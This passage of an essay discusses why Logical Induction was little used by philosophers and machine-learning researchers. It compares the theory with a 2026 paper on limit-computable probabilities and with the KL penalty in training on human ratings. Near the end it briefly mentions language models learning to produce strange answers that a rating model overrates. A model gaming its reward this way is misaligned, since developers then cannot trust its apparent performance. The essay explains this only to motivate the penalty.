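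He wants a general ideal that respects computability, which is close to what logical induction offers. He notes that there are no "computable versions of Dutch book" theorems yet. Logical induction at least comes close to providing one, because it has a computable market that no bookmaker can exploit if the bookmaker is a program. It isn't exactly what he asks for, since the market's prices change from day to day and are not coherent on any particular day. Still, one would expect him to mention it, but he cites Hacking and Pettigrew for a "compelling response" to the problem of logical omniscience, and not Garrabrant.

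### A theorem about computable probabilities

In June 2026 Lopez-Wild, Antoine Mercier and Elijah Spiegel wrote about a topic still closer to logical induction. They start from two requirements that Hilary Putnam had set for a theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, so that the theory could serve as the design for a learning machine. They take this to mean that the language should include arithmetic and, ideally, that a program should be able to calculate the probabilities.

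In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir gave every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1 and left only empirical matters uncertain, such as whether the fiftieth swan is white. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities. Gaifman and Snir replied that defining them for simple empirical sentences was enough. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the arithmetic that made the language rich. They therefore require certainty only about what the axioms prove, which is the same notion of coherence that Garrabrant and colleagues use.

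No program can calculate coherent probabilities of this kind, for the reason given at the start. No program can even produce estimates that only ever rise towards the correct values. If one could, its estimates would give lower bounds on the probabilities of a statement and its negation. Estimates of 29% for the statement and 70% for the negation, for example, would put the statement's probability between 29% and 30%. With more computing time this gap would become as small as one liked, so the program could calculate the probabilities, which is impossible. The same argument rules out estimates that only ever fall.

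The best remaining option is a program whose estimates move up and down and reach the right value only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues show that such probabilities exist. Their construction goes through every sentence in some order and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it. Accepted sentences get a probability of 1 and the others get 0. Someone already certain of everything can't learn from evidence, so the final version mixes several such lists, which start from different observations about the world.

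A program can't tell in advance whether a sentence has a refutation, but it can accept the sentence until it finds a refutation. Suppose the sentence "the 10^100th digit of pi is 0" comes before the sentences about the other nine values. The program then gives it a probability of 100%. If the digit is 7, the estimate drops to 0% only when the program refutes the sentence, which might take longer than the age of the universe. Until then, its estimate is worse than an ordinary person's guess of 10%.

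Mercier and colleagues are dissatisfied with their own construction because nobody can know how close an estimate is to its limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on long-run results, as they recognise, but statisticians usually know how fast their methods converge. In an opinion poll on an evenly divided question, for example, raising the number of respondents from 100 to 10,000 cuts the typical error from 5 percentage points to 0.5. The limit-computable probabilities come with no such rate of convergence.

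They end by admitting that they are "still unsure" how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. One idea they mention is to allow logically inconsistent worlds and require only that a person who has learned both A and "A implies B" can conclude B.

### How logical induction avoids the theorem

Logical induction had already given a possible answer to this question. It does not contradict the theorem, because none of its sets of probabilities is both computable and coherent. A program can calculate the prices for any given day, which are not fully coherent but converge to prices that are. A program can only approach these limiting prices, so they are limit-computable, which Mercier and colleagues prove is the best possible.

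Logical induction also works much as they suggest, because its plausible worlds need not be consistent with arithmetic. Once the deductive process has produced A and "A implies B", B is true in every plausible world.

Their complaint about rates still applies to logical induction's limiting prices, as it does to the 2026 construction. Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that no program can compute, for each theorem, a date by which its price will be close to $1.

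A logical inductor has to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit occurs in pi, as it sets its daily prices. It therefore learns logically in a sense that the construction Mercier and colleagues describe does not, since an estimate in that construction need not be a sensible guess at all before the limit. But the logical inductor's guarantee also sets no date by which it must have learned a pattern, so it may not satisfy someone who thinks that falling slightly short is as bad as falling far short.

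Mercier and colleagues do not cite *Logical Induction*. One of them had worked with Garrabrant, so the paper's obscurity probably doesn't explain the omission. They may have regarded logical inductors as just another method that works only in the limit, or may not have seen the connection. A reader of their paper would not learn that anyone had proposed a computable method that learns logically.

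### What the test shows about philosophers

Some philosophers have taken an interest. Corfield questioned the theory in detail in 2016, and his exchange with Benson-Tilsen about analogy remains one of the most substantial responses from a philosopher. Later work has also had a small presence in the field between philosophy and computer science. The 2023 TARK conference included the theory of agents by Oesterheld and colleagues, though one of them, Demski, was from MIRI.

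Circumstances may not fully explain the lack of wider interest in logical induction. Philosophers often want to know whether a particular person's belief is rational now, and the logical induction criterion can't be used to judge a belief on any particular day. Pettigrew's theory can, even when the person is a first-year student halfway through a truth table. A philosopher who had read both papers could reasonably find his more useful. But unfamiliarity with logical induction more simply explains why Pettigrew himself didn't use it, because he discusses several rival approaches and explains how his differs from them.

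### People who already knew the theory

If circumstances were the main obstacle, people who didn't face them should have made more use of the result. Dewey and Christiano were the best-placed outsiders. They had heard about logical induction before it was public, and they didn't need a journal version or a shorter exposition because they could ask the authors. Yet Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on the whole, and when Christiano later wanted a theory of informal mathematical arguments, he developed a different one.

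The advisers leaned towards machine learning, though, and doubted that MIRI's research would make AI safer, so they could think the theory was good mathematics and still see no use for it. The anonymous researcher whose review influenced the 2017 grant admired it, but nobody has publicly connected that person's later work with logical induction, so they may not have used it either.

Critch's example is stronger evidence, because he co-wrote the logical induction paper and so understood it. After he left MIRI, he had a university position and colleagues in machine learning, which should have removed most of the practical obstacles. *ARCHES*, which he wrote with Krueger, still recommended improving the theory before expecting it to predict the results of experiments. Although he had reasons to want the theory to succeed, he attributed the problem to what it leaves out.

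Better circumstances would probably have made logical induction more widely known, especially among philosophers. They would have been less likely to lead to its use in machine learning, where people with good access to it had no clear way to apply it.

A formal idea that did enter practice shows what was missing. When developers train a language model on human ratings, they usually use a second model to predict the ratings, and the language model can learn to produce strange answers that this second model overrates. Developers therefore penalise the language model for moving too far from a reference model, typically a copy saved before this stage of training. They score an answer as

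predicted rating − β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model).

If the predicted rating is 3, β is 0.5, and the new model is eight times as likely as the reference model to give this answer, the score is 3 − 0.5 × ln 8, or about 1.96. The penalty has a respectable theory behind it, but an engineer can use it without knowing that theory. Both probabilities take little compute to calculate, β is the only new number to choose, and the effect shows up within a single training run. The penalty also dealt with a fault that developers could already see. It could spread without journal publication, and it would have been just as easy to adopt if its inventors had changed careers the following year. *Logical Induction* contains no comparable term that an engineer could add to a training program.
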